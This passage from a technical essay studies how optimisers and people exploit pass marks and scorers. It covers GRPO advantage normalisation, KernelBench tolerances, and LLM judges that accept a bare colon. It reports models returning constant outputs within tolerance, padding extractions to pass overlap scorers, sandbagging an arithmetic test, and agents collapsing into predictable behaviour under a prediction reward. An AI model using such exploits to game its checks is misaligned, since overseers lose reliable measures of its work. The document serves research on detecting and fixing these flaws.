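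The SEC has used it as a reason to look closer. BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (June 2018) reported that enforcement officials had asked at least 10 companies about accounting adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share, in an inquiry that grew out of the paper. The SEC (2020) later announced the first cases from a programme that searches company data for signs of managed earnings. It settled with Interface and Fulton Financial over improperly reported quarterly figures that had met or beaten analysts' consensus estimates.

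### Fuel economy ratings and school tests

Carmakers' adjustments are different because the improvement can be real. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars with poor fuel economy changes in steps. A car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon is taxed $1,000, and one rated at 22.5 is not taxed. Over 150,000 miles, the extra 0.1 miles per gallon saves about 30 gallons, or roughly $100 of fuel at $3.50 a gallon. Raising the rating from 22.5 to 23.5 would save about 284 gallons over the same distance but would not reduce the tax.

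In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied this tax and the fuel economy labels that US law requires on new cars. They use "notch" to mean a point where a marginal change in behaviour brings a sudden change in a tax or subsidy. The labels also create notches because they show whole numbers, so a rating just above the rounding line appears a full mile per gallon higher than one just below it. They found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just barely qualify for the better treatment.

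The cars do burn less fuel because of the notch, but the same money would save more fuel if it were spent on the cheapest improvements. A manufacturer with a car at 22.4 mpg will spend up to $1,000 per car to save those 30 gallons, while a manufacturer with a car at 23 mpg gets nothing from the tax for an improvement that might save far more fuel for a tenth of the money.

Schools have less control over a pupil's score than a carmaker has over a rating, so they direct their effort differently. The No Child Left Behind Act, which reached Chicago's schools in 2002, judged American schools largely by how many pupils scored above a proficiency line. A pupil's score depends partly on luck, so a school can only change the pupil's chance of passing. Suppose the line is at 60, luck varies scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and extra tutoring adds 5 points to any pupil's expected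 score.

| Expected score | Chance of passing | Chance after tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 58 | 42.1% | 61.8% | 19.7 points |
| 85 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 points |

Each pupil learns the same amount from an hour of tutoring, but an hour spent on the pupil at 58 improves the school's record about 40 times as much. More generally, if v is a pupil's expected score, c the pass mark and f the bell curve that describes the luck, one more point of v raises the chance of passing by about f(c − v). This increase is largest when v is at the pass mark and shrinks as v moves away in either direction. When luck affects scores less, tutoring substantially improves the school's record only for pupils in a narrower range around the pass mark.

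Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested this in Chicago, which had introduced its own similar scheme in 1996. They compared fifth-graders who took the tests under each new scheme with slightly earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

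The proficiency requirements were stricter in some grades and programmes than in others, and the gains shifted with them towards pupils near whichever pass mark applied. A general improvement in teaching might also have failed to help the weakest pupils, but this shift is hard to explain without the pass mark. This is also the most worrying of the human results, because the trivial improvement harms other pupils. A few extra points are a real gain for a pupil at 58, but the school made time for them by not spending it on the pupil at 30.

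### Speed-ups that count by a hair

KernelBench's fast_p measure sets a pass mark for speed at p times the speed of the reference code. At p = 1, the pass mark is the same as the speed of a kernel that makes no improvement.

Timings vary a little from run to run. A kernel that does the same work as the reference in the same way has a true speed-up of 1, so its measured speed-up will be above 1 about half the time. A system that may submit ten such kernels and keep the best has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of at least one "success". Averaging over many timing runs reduces the noise, but each such kernel still has an even chance of passing unless the pass mark is set some distance above 1.

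Benchmark reports often leave readers unable to judge such differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

At p = 1.2 the copied kernel no longer passes, because with timing noise of 1% it would need an error 20 times the usual size. The incentive at the cutoff remains, but it moves to the new pass mark. A kernel with a true speed-up of 1.19 will pass in about one measurement out of five, so a developer who has reached 1.19 is better off measuring again than looking for a further 10%.

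On KernelBench's middle level, about 70% of the kernels from the trained model AutoTriton that matched or beat the reference were less than 1.2 times as fast. This is not yet evidence that the pass mark causes results to cluster just above it, because small speed-ups are easier to find than large ones even without a pass mark. A test would also need the number of kernels that were just slower than the reference.

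### A tolerance is a budget

Correctness has a pass mark too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two honest programs that add the same figures in a different order can give slightly different totals. A checker therefore accepts an output a when it lies close enough to the reference value r, commonly by the rule

|a − r| ≤ α + ρ|r|,

where α is an absolute allowance and ρ a relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. The designers meant the allowance to cover rounding. To a program that searches for speed, it is a quantity of error that costs nothing, and the search will spend it wherever error can buy time.

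The simplest way to gain speed within the allowed error is to lower numerical precision. A number stored in 16 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 32, and many kernels spend most of their time moving numbers to and from memory, so switching formats can nearly double their speed. A common 16-bit format introduces a relative error of at most about 0.0005 per stored number, well within an allowance of 0.01. Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much accuracy the user needs. Much of machine learning works well at 16 bits, and an engineer might have made the same choice. But if the user needed 32-bit accuracy, the change made the program worse while improving its score.

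The absolute allowance α permits a less defensible kind of speed-up, in which the kernel skips the computation entirely. Suppose a task asks for the average of a million random numbers centred on zero with a spread of 1. The right answer is typically about 0.001 in size, so a kernel that always returns 0 is well within 0.01 of it. This flaw in the checker lets the kernel pass as correct with an enormous speed-up.

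In 2025, METR removed tasks from its own version of KernelBench if their outputs were too small or too uniform. Sakana AI, whose automated kernel-writing system had exploited flaws in its scoring code earlier that year, published robust-kbench, which checks kernels under more varied conditions. The maintainers of KernelBench made the tolerance depend on the number format. The new tolerance for 32-bit arithmetic is 0.0001, a hundredth of the old one. It can't be zero, because a good parallel program has to add numbers in a different order from the reference, which can change the rounding. A checker that required an exact match would fail the kernels that the benchmark is meant to find.

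Scorers of text also use tolerances, and the same tolerance can both pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems that review contracts and pick out the passage that breaks a rule. The scorer compares the system's passage with the human reviewer's by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. An extraction passes at 0.50 or above. Wahi found that the scorer failed extractions for leaving out boilerplate or replacing skipped text with an ellipsis, even though a human reader judged them correct.

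Suppose the reviewer's passage has 40 different words, of which 18 carry the point. A system that returns only those 18 scores 18/40 = 0.45 and fails. If it adds any two of the passage's other words, which are boilerplate, it scores 20/40 = 0.5 and passes. A system that copies the whole passage along with 40 other words from the page scores 40/80 = 0.5, which also passes. An optimiser would therefore learn that padding is the easiest way to pass. Padding makes the output less useful to a lawyer.

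### Verdicts that flip

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a language model as the judge. It usually returns yes or no, or a whole number from 1 to 5, but the probability behind that verdict may vary much more finely. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 49% answers no, and at 51% it answers yes, so an edit that raises the probability by two points can earn the entire reward. The same edit doesn't change the reward for an answer at 20% or 90%.

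Superficial edits can change a judge's verdict. Wahi observed judges giving too much credit to idiomatic names, tidy structure and descriptive comments in code, and too little weight to defects that only show when the code runs. Descriptive comments take only seconds to add. In Wahi's other paper, the pass rate for explanations jumped when they adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raises the question of how many had been just below the pass mark.

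In an extreme case, a response can pass without containing an answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and decide whether the response matches the reference. The judges often accepted responses that consisted only of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing little more than such openers, because the judge rewarded them.

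This case belongs with the trivial improvements because the yes/no verdict gave a colon as much reward as a full solution, though a colon solves no part of a problem and so is not even a small improvement. A judge that had to award marks for each step would have had more chances to detect that there were none, though it might have had other flaws. Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge on about 20,000 extra examples in which a bare opening sentence counted as wrong, and it then rejected nearly all such responses. This fixes the known flaw, but a policy that trains against the new judge for long enough may exploit another.

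Rewriting the judge's instructions seems to help less. Wahi revised a judge's rubric over six rounds to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores, but progress levelled off. The only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

In an early prototype of that process, the judge rated code from 1 to 5, and its ratings were off by 0.96 points on average. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the process kept whichever version had the smallest error. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the software that read its output filled in a default of 3 every time. The error fell to 0.92, so the process adopted the placeholder.

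Giving every program the same score can produce a lower average error than ranking them well. Suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 3, 4, 5 and 5. The judge ranks the programs almost perfectly but is off by 1.25 on average. A flat 3 is off by only 0.5, though it doesn't distinguish the best program from the worst. In Wahi's case, the measured gain was only 0.04 points, on a benchmark of 54 code directories, of which people had scored 15 and a calibrated model the other 39. The new rubric contained no words, but a gain that small would have been weak grounds for a change even if it had.

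### Aiming at the line, or being selected towards it

The managers in the earnings studies could see the unrounded figure, knew the threshold, and had time to act. Carmakers can likewise test a vehicle and adjust it. How much of this applies to a language model that never sees its score?

People can also produce results that just clear a pass mark without aiming for it. Scientific journals have long favoured results with a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of getting data at least as striking if there were no real effect. Published papers contain suspiciously many values just below 0.05. Some come from cheating, but others come mainly from selection and partly from self-serving judgement. For example, a researcher might try two defensible analyses, get 0.07 from one and 0.04 from the other, and sincerely conclude that the second was the right choice.

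Selection alone leaves a different trace from aiming, however, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to test a model. Many training runs add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The best policy under such a penalty gives an output y with reward r(y) the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs that both pass have the same r, so training multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays as it was. Failures become rarer. Narrow passes do not gain on comfortable ones.

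The first column of the hypothetical table below shows the speed-ups of kernels written by a model. Perfect selection removes every failure and changes nothing else. In the last column, the model instead raises every near miss to just above the pass mark and leaves the other kernels unchanged.

| Speed-up | Before training | After pure selection | After aiming at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
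| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 15% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Above 1.5 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |

Half of the passing kernels are narrow passes before training, and the share is still half after pure selection. It rises to two thirds after aiming. A large group just above the pass mark is therefore not enough to show that a model is aiming for it.

In real training, however, policy gradient without a strong penalty reinforces common outputs faster than rare ones, as with the rewrites that saved 0.1 and 40 seconds. Narrow passes are usually the common ones, so they can crowd out better solutions even if the model isn't aiming for the pass mark. A growing excess of scores just above the mark would then be real, and the designer would have good reason to care about it, but it would be weak evidence of what the model represents or intends.

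The human comparison is closer for agents. A coding agent that can run the benchmark sees 0.98 on its own timer, changes a setting, sees 1.01 and stops. It has the information the managers had and a similar opportunity to act on it. Models can also act on a cutoff they have only read about, as some did when they deliberately failed Meinke and colleagues' arithmetic test. It seems reasonable, then, to expect human-style bunching from agents that know the pass mark and can measure themselves against it, but to be much less confident about a policy that encounters the pass mark only through the reward at the end of training.

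### Looking for bunching in model outputs

No one seems to have published a bunching test on the outputs of a trained language model. A baseline would be easier to get than in the human versions, because a researcher can compare the trained model's outputs with samples from the same model before training. Economists have to guess what companies would have reported without rounding.

Kernel speed-ups are an obvious place to start looking for scores bunched just above a pass mark, which here is a speed-up of 1. Kernels that merely repeat the reference code will also cluster around 1, but timing noise spreads them evenly on both sides. A cluster is therefore suspicious only if it has more kernels just above 1 than just below it in fresh timings that played no part in choosing the kernels.

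Errors inside a numerical tolerance would probably give a clearer answer. A legitimate 32-bit kernel typically differs from the reference by far less than 0.01, whereas a model that has learned to exploit the tolerance should produce many errors close to the limit and few just beyond it. Researchers could look for similar clustering around 0.50 in the overlap scores in Wahi's contract reviews.

To detect a 20% excess in one bin at three times the chance variation, the expected count n must satisfy 0.2n ≥ 3√n, so that bin alone needs an expected count of at least 225. One attempt at each of KernelBench's 250 tasks gives far too few results. A hundred attempts at each gives 25,000, but attempts at the same task resemble one another, so they provide less information than 25,000 independent results would.

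The strongest design would borrow from the Chicago study by varying the pass mark. A researcher could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a pass mark of 1.0 and the other with 1.2, and compare where their speed-ups cluster. If each copy's speed-ups clustered just above its own pass mark, the natural difficulty of the tasks could not explain the difference.

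## Why does scoring answers against their own group magnify tiny differences?

A designer may replace a pass mark with a finer score, such as a number from 0 to 1 with three decimal places, so that a tiny improvement earns only a tiny reward. This can fail under GRPO because the method rescales the scores before using them to update the model, which can make a gap of 0.003 count as much as a gap of 1.

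### From scores to advantages

A score of 0.7 is good news if a model usually gets 0.4 on a prompt and bad news if it usually gets 0.9. Training therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what the model normally scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, gets its baseline from a second neural network about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Their method, GRPO, handles each prompt in five steps:

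1. The model writes a group of G answers. The original experiments used 64, and many later ones use 8.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a score r.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean score r̄ from each score.
4. It divides each result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the answer's advantage, A = (r − r̄)/σ.
5. The training update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and pushes harder when the advantage is larger.

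Shao and colleagues explain that the subtraction saves memory and computation, and that it suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. They give no separate reason for the division. Rescaling advantages was already common in reinforcement learning, though usually over a whole batch of prompts, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It generally appeals to engineers because, like reward clipping in the Atari games, it lets them keep one learning rate (the setting for step size) for scores on very different scales.

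### A gap of 0.003 against a gap of 1

The table applies the formula to two groups of four answers.

| Scores | Mean | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.701, 0.702, 0.703, 0.704 | 0.7025 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The answers in the first group are almost equally good, while two answers in the second group fail and two succeed. Yet training reinforces the best answer in the first group more strongly than a successful answer in the second.

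Multiplying every score in a group by the same number doesn't change the normalized scores, because the gaps and σ grow or shrink together. For the same reason, making a shaping reward smaller may not make it safer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports training runs that collapsed in this way. In a group of two, the better answer gets 1 and the worse one gets −1, whether their original scores differ by 0.001 or by 1.

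The magnification depends on the other scores in the group. If the scores are 0.1, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, σ is 0.26 and the advantages are −1.73, 0.573, 0.577 and 0.581. The one bad answer widens the spread so much that the tiny differences among the others hardly matter. Tiny differences are fully magnified only when the group contains no larger ones, which happens more often as training makes a model's answers more alike.

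Programmers usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the top advantage in the first group only from 1.34 to 1.23, so it does little to limit the magnification unless σ is even smaller.

Pass/fail scores avoid this problem. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, σ always lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it magnifies differences by similar amounts in every group. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they train language models to answer Reddit users' requests for recommendations. They considered rewarding each suggested film by the share of repliers who named it. A film that one of 40 repliers named would earn 0.025, but if no other list in the group scored a hit at that position, it would get the same advantage as a film that all 40 named.

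One of Li and colleagues' runs with this averaged reward diverged. A different model trained normally on the same reward once they controlled the length of its lists, so they describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. Their final method uses a 0/1 reward, which keeps σ large but loses the information that a finer score was supposed to add.

### What the 1/σ factor does to an update

Write ∇log π(y) for the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make answer y more likely. For one prompt, leaving out the safeguards that limit large updates, the change to the model is proportional to

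(1/σ) × (1/G) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log π(yᵢ).

The factor 1/σ is about 894 in the first group of the example and 2 in the second. But the gaps rᵢ − r̄ shrink along with σ, so the average squared advantage is 1 in every group that has any spread. A near-tie therefore produces an update of roughly ordinary size, although one proportional to the gaps would be several hundred times smaller. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, derives the same factor and concludes that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, which would be true if the gaps stayed fixed.

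Full-size updates are a particular problem when the gaps are smaller than the scorer's own errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how often an advantage has the right sign. If an answer's true score differs from the group mean by Δ, and the scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of s, the probability is

Φ(Δ / (s√(1 − 1/G))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Suppose s is 0.01 and the true scores are 0.701 to 0.704. The best answer is 0.0015 above the mean, so its advantage is positive only 57% of the time. With the same scorer, a successful answer in the second group would practically always get a positive advantage.

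Random scoring errors partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias adds up. If a scorer gives slightly darker pictures an extra 0.001, and the pictures in a group are otherwise equally good, GRPO pushes the generator towards darker pictures every time, as strongly as if the difference in scores were large.

### Rising scores and darkening pictures

Wang and colleagues observed something very similar when they trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. In separate runs they used different reward models, each of which scores one image at a time. With UnifiedReward, the scores rose while the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the scores also kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated from around step 160.

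The Pref-GRPO paper attributes the problem to "illusory advantage", the large advantages that GRPO produces from tightly clustered scores. It reports that HPSv2's scores varied less within each group than UnifiedReward's, and that images went wrong sooner when HPSv2 was the reward model. This fits the explanation, but two reward models are a small sample, and they also differ in their biases. Those biases matter because GRPO can magnify a preference for dark or saturated images only if the scorer already has one.

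Other automatic scores were a poor way to detect the reward hacking. The model trained on HPSv2 beat the untrained one on all four of the study's image-quality measures, three of which were not used in training. But its score on UniGenBench, which tests whether images follow their prompts, fell from 61.30 to 58.77.

The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model picks the better image from every pair in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins, and GRPO computes advantages from the win rates as usual. The images kept their original style during long training runs, and the results on two benchmarks were better.

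| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were on rendering text and logical relationships, at about 12 points each. Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the results. Its judgements matched the majority of five human annotators in 83% of a sample of 400. Scores also improved on GenEval, an older benchmark from outside the team, but by less.

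The fourth row is the most informative because it keeps the UnifiedReward scores and changes only how training uses them. Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the dark drift, but it raised the UniGenBench result by only 0.70 points out of a total gain of 5.84. The other 5.14 points came with switching to a judge that compares images directly. The pictures support the conclusion that relative comparison makes training more stable, but most of the benchmark gain seems to come from the better judge.

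### Do win rates remove the magnification?

Suppose a judge ranks the four answers from the first group in the order of their scores. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before.

A larger spread of rewards, which Wang and colleagues list among the benefits of win rates, does not make near-ties count for less, because GRPO still divides by that spread (σ). Win rates also ignore the size of quality differences, as completely as the division does. Four images can receive rewards from 0 to 1 whether they are almost identical or range from dreadful to excellent.

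The conversion may instead have helped by limiting how much advantage a single image can receive. In a group of eight, an image whose score is far from the rest can receive an advantage of up to 2.65, but with win rates from a consistent ranking, the maximum is 1.53. An image that happens to trigger the scorer's bias is therefore reinforced less. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

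Win rates also hide progress, because when every comparison has a winner, the average win rate in a group is one half however good the answers become. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) shows more generally that GRPO then trains each answer to beat the others in its group, although the group's total reward cannot rise. The judge will keep picking winners, and the updates will continue, even after the model has nothing worthwhile left to learn on a prompt.

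The remedy therefore depends on what the judge does with near-ties. There is evidence that comparing answers directly can find real differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of pairs tied. When it compared the two responses directly, only 3.9% tied. Where the separate scores tied but the reference used as the truth showed a difference, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

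That accuracy applies to pairs with a real difference. When there is no real difference, a judge that almost never declares a tie will usually pick a winner anyway. People seem more willing to declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models, and found a median tie rate of 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when the two models were closely matched.

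Allowing ties helps only if the formula handles them well. Pref-GRPO counts wins and has no term for ties. If a judge calls every pair in a group a tie, all the win rates are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is the right result. But the judge might instead find one winner among the six pairs of four images and call the other five ties.

| Credit for a tie | Winner's advantage | Loser's advantage | Other two images |
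|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| Half a win to each image | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 each |

When ties earn no credit, a single preference, which may be accidental, pushes the winner up more strongly than a complete ranking would. This scoring also penalizes the two images that tied with everything. Half credit for ties leaves those two unaffected, but the division still turns the single preference into a full-size update.

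A judge can also be consistent without being right, as it would be if it always preferred the darker picture. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge assess eight answers to each of 500 prompts four times, and its rewards varied about 38% less when it ranked all eight together than when it scored them one by one. Wang and colleagues tested errors by reversing a random 10% of verdicts during training, which lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.46 to 67.92. The method therefore tolerates random mistakes, but a consistent preference for one style is a harder test because those mistakes do not cancel out.

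Comparing images also takes longer than scoring them. Eight images need eight scores but 28 comparisons, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### When discarding magnitude is the aim

Evolution strategies, an earlier family of methods, deliberately discarded the size of differences between scores. They make many randomly altered copies of a model's parameters, score each copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that did well. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) replaced the scores with ranks before each update to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to get stuck early on a mediocre solution.

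Suppose four copies score 10, 11, 12 and 5,000 points in a game. If the method divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the last copy gets 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so one lucky result determines almost the whole update. A common ranking rule, which *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) sets out, divides each copy's rank by the number of copies and subtracts 0.5. Under this rule, the four copies get −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

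Ranking also keeps the updates the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms, which is why *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses it. This is useful when a user trusts the order of the scores but not their spacing. However, it also means that scores of 10.00, 10.01, 10.02 and 10.03 produce the same update as the game with the 5,000-point outlier. Salimans and colleagues trained on game scores and simulated walking, so small biases were less of a risk for them than for someone who trains on a judge's opinion of a picture.

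### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation σ works as an adaptive step size. A training step follows the slope of the reward at the model's current position, and it can overshoot if the slope changes quickly nearby. For pass/fail rewards, they prove that a prompt's curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is at most a constant times the variance σ². When a model almost always fails or almost always passes a prompt, σ is small and the slope changes slowly, so the larger step produced by dividing by σ is safe.

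Their proof that this speeds up learning assumes a simplified model, exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and prompts whose updates do not interfere with each other. Experiments give the claim some support. On grade-school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about equally well with and without the division for the first 100 training steps. By step 300, the version with the division was about 3 percentage points ahead on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the gap then narrowed. The difference disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. Li and colleagues also found that the division helped their 2-billion-parameter recommender, even with the averaged reward.

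These results are good evidence for dividing by σ when rewards are pass/fail, where σ has a natural lower limit. The argument only partly carries over to finer scores, where σ may be small just because the scorer measures hardly any difference between the answers. Multiplying all scores by 0.001 still makes the slope and the curvature 1,000 times smaller, so a step size 1,000 times larger is the efficient way to raise the score. But raising the score efficiently doesn't help if the remaining differences between answers are worthless.

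Magnifying a tiny difference sometimes favours the better behaviour. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can bluff for a reward b or make an honest attempt, which earns r if it is valid. When r is only just above b and all the attempts in a group are valid, dividing by the group's spread in rewards pushes the model strongly towards honest attempts.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ. It also drops a division by the length of each answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted to remove two biases, not to address near-ties or reward hacking. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and dividing by length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. In their experiments on maths problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially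 shorter.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive that with pass/fail rewards, a GRPO update is proportional to σ and a Dr. GRPO update to σ². A prompt that a model solves once in eight attempts therefore gets 66% as much weight under GRPO as one it solves four times, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. The extra weight that Liu, Chen and colleagues call a bias may therefore be useful to a designer with many hard problems.

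A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The next table compares the rules on a batch of only the two groups from the first example.

| Rule | Advantage of the answer scoring 0.704 | Advantage of an answer scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.34 | 1 |
| GRPO on win rates | 1.34 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 0.004 | 1.36 |

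Under the last two rules, success in the second group counts 333 times as much as the lead in the first. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested such rules on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the division made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rewards soon became the same, but made little difference on hard ones. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

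Neither rule protects completely. Most language models are trained with an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. If the answers within every group come to score nearly the same, the optimiser gradually restores much of the step size that Dr. GRPO removed. A batch-wide standard deviation also shrinks, so dividing by it magnifies small differences again. Both rules help most while some prompts in the batch still produce answers of clearly different quality.

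## What does this magnification do to language models in training?

Under pass/fail scoring, a group of answers that all fail has no effect on the model, because the scores are equal and every advantage is zero. Designers often add a small shaping reward, for partial progress or a shorter answer, so that the model can learn from these groups. The answers in an all-fail group then differ in score only by this small reward, and GRPO magnifies that difference to about the size of one between passing and failing.

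All-fail groups are common on hard tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, all G answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives this probability as 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%.

### Why a smaller bonus does not help

Let sᵢ be the shaping score of answer i, λ the coefficient that sets the size of the shaping reward, and C the reward that every failed answer receives. The total reward is C + λsᵢ. The group's mean is C + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσₛ, where σₛ is the standard deviation of the shaping scores. With the small constant ε that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

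Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ + ε).

When λσₛ is much larger than ε, λ cancels and leaves (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ. Making the bonus ten times smaller as a precaution therefore doesn't change the update.

The next table covers four answers with shaping scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It shows the gap in advantage between the answers scoring 0.2 and 0.6, which both fail the task. In the last column, the answer scoring 0.8 solves the task and earns an extra 1.

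| λ | Gap when all four fail | Gap when one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 1.79 | 0.0009 |

λ works as the designer intended if there is at least one success. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same contrast for a method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. An answer that agrees receives at least 0.95 and one that disagrees receives −1, so the small extra reward can never lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when all the answers agree, the extra reward provides the entire learning signal.

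Wang proves the cancellation for agents that also lose some reward for invalid actions. λ cancels as long as λσₛ is much larger than both ε and σₚ, the spread of those penalties within the group. Once λσₛ is well below σₚ, the penalties determine the advantages and the shaping reward has little effect. Without penalties, λ has to be extremely small before it affects the advantages. Wang's software sets ε to 0.000001, so in the example above λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 to halve them.

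### Agents that learned to be predictable

Wang's study covers 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished at publication, with predictions registered in advance. Most of the runs use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a job. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing the job and 0 for failing.

Before each step, the agent also predicts what it will observe next, such as its location and the state of nearby containers. A program scores the prediction's accuracy, Φ, from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the real observation. The agent's extra reward is λ times the change in Φ since the previous step, with λ normally 0.1. This reward is meant to make the agent better at its task by teaching it to foresee the results of its actions, and to give it something to learn from at every step, even before its first success.

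Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO and tested the final versions on 140 games.

| Model size | Success without the prediction reward | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% |

In all three collapsed runs, prediction accuracy rose to 100%. The agents had learned to act in ways that made the next observation easy to predict. In a replay of 12 episodes, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy agent. It completed no tasks, although it made far fewer invalid moves and behaved better than the healthy agent on every surface measure that Wang logged.

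Wang compares this to the "dark room problem", an old objection to the theory that minds try to minimise surprise. The objection is that a mind with this goal would do best to find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

The collapse was self-reinforcing. Early in training, every attempt failed in most groups, so the prediction reward determined those groups' updates and pushed the agents towards familiar places. The agents then succeeded less often, which produced more all-fail groups. The share of all-fail groups rose to 100% and stayed there in two runs where Wang logged it throughout. The larger models improved for the first 20 to 25 steps before they declined, so a short trial run would have looked promising.

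Wang then varied the coefficient on the 4-billion-parameter model. Unless noted otherwise, success rates from here on are averages over the last six of the smaller tests run during training.

| λ | Scale of advantages in all-fail groups | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

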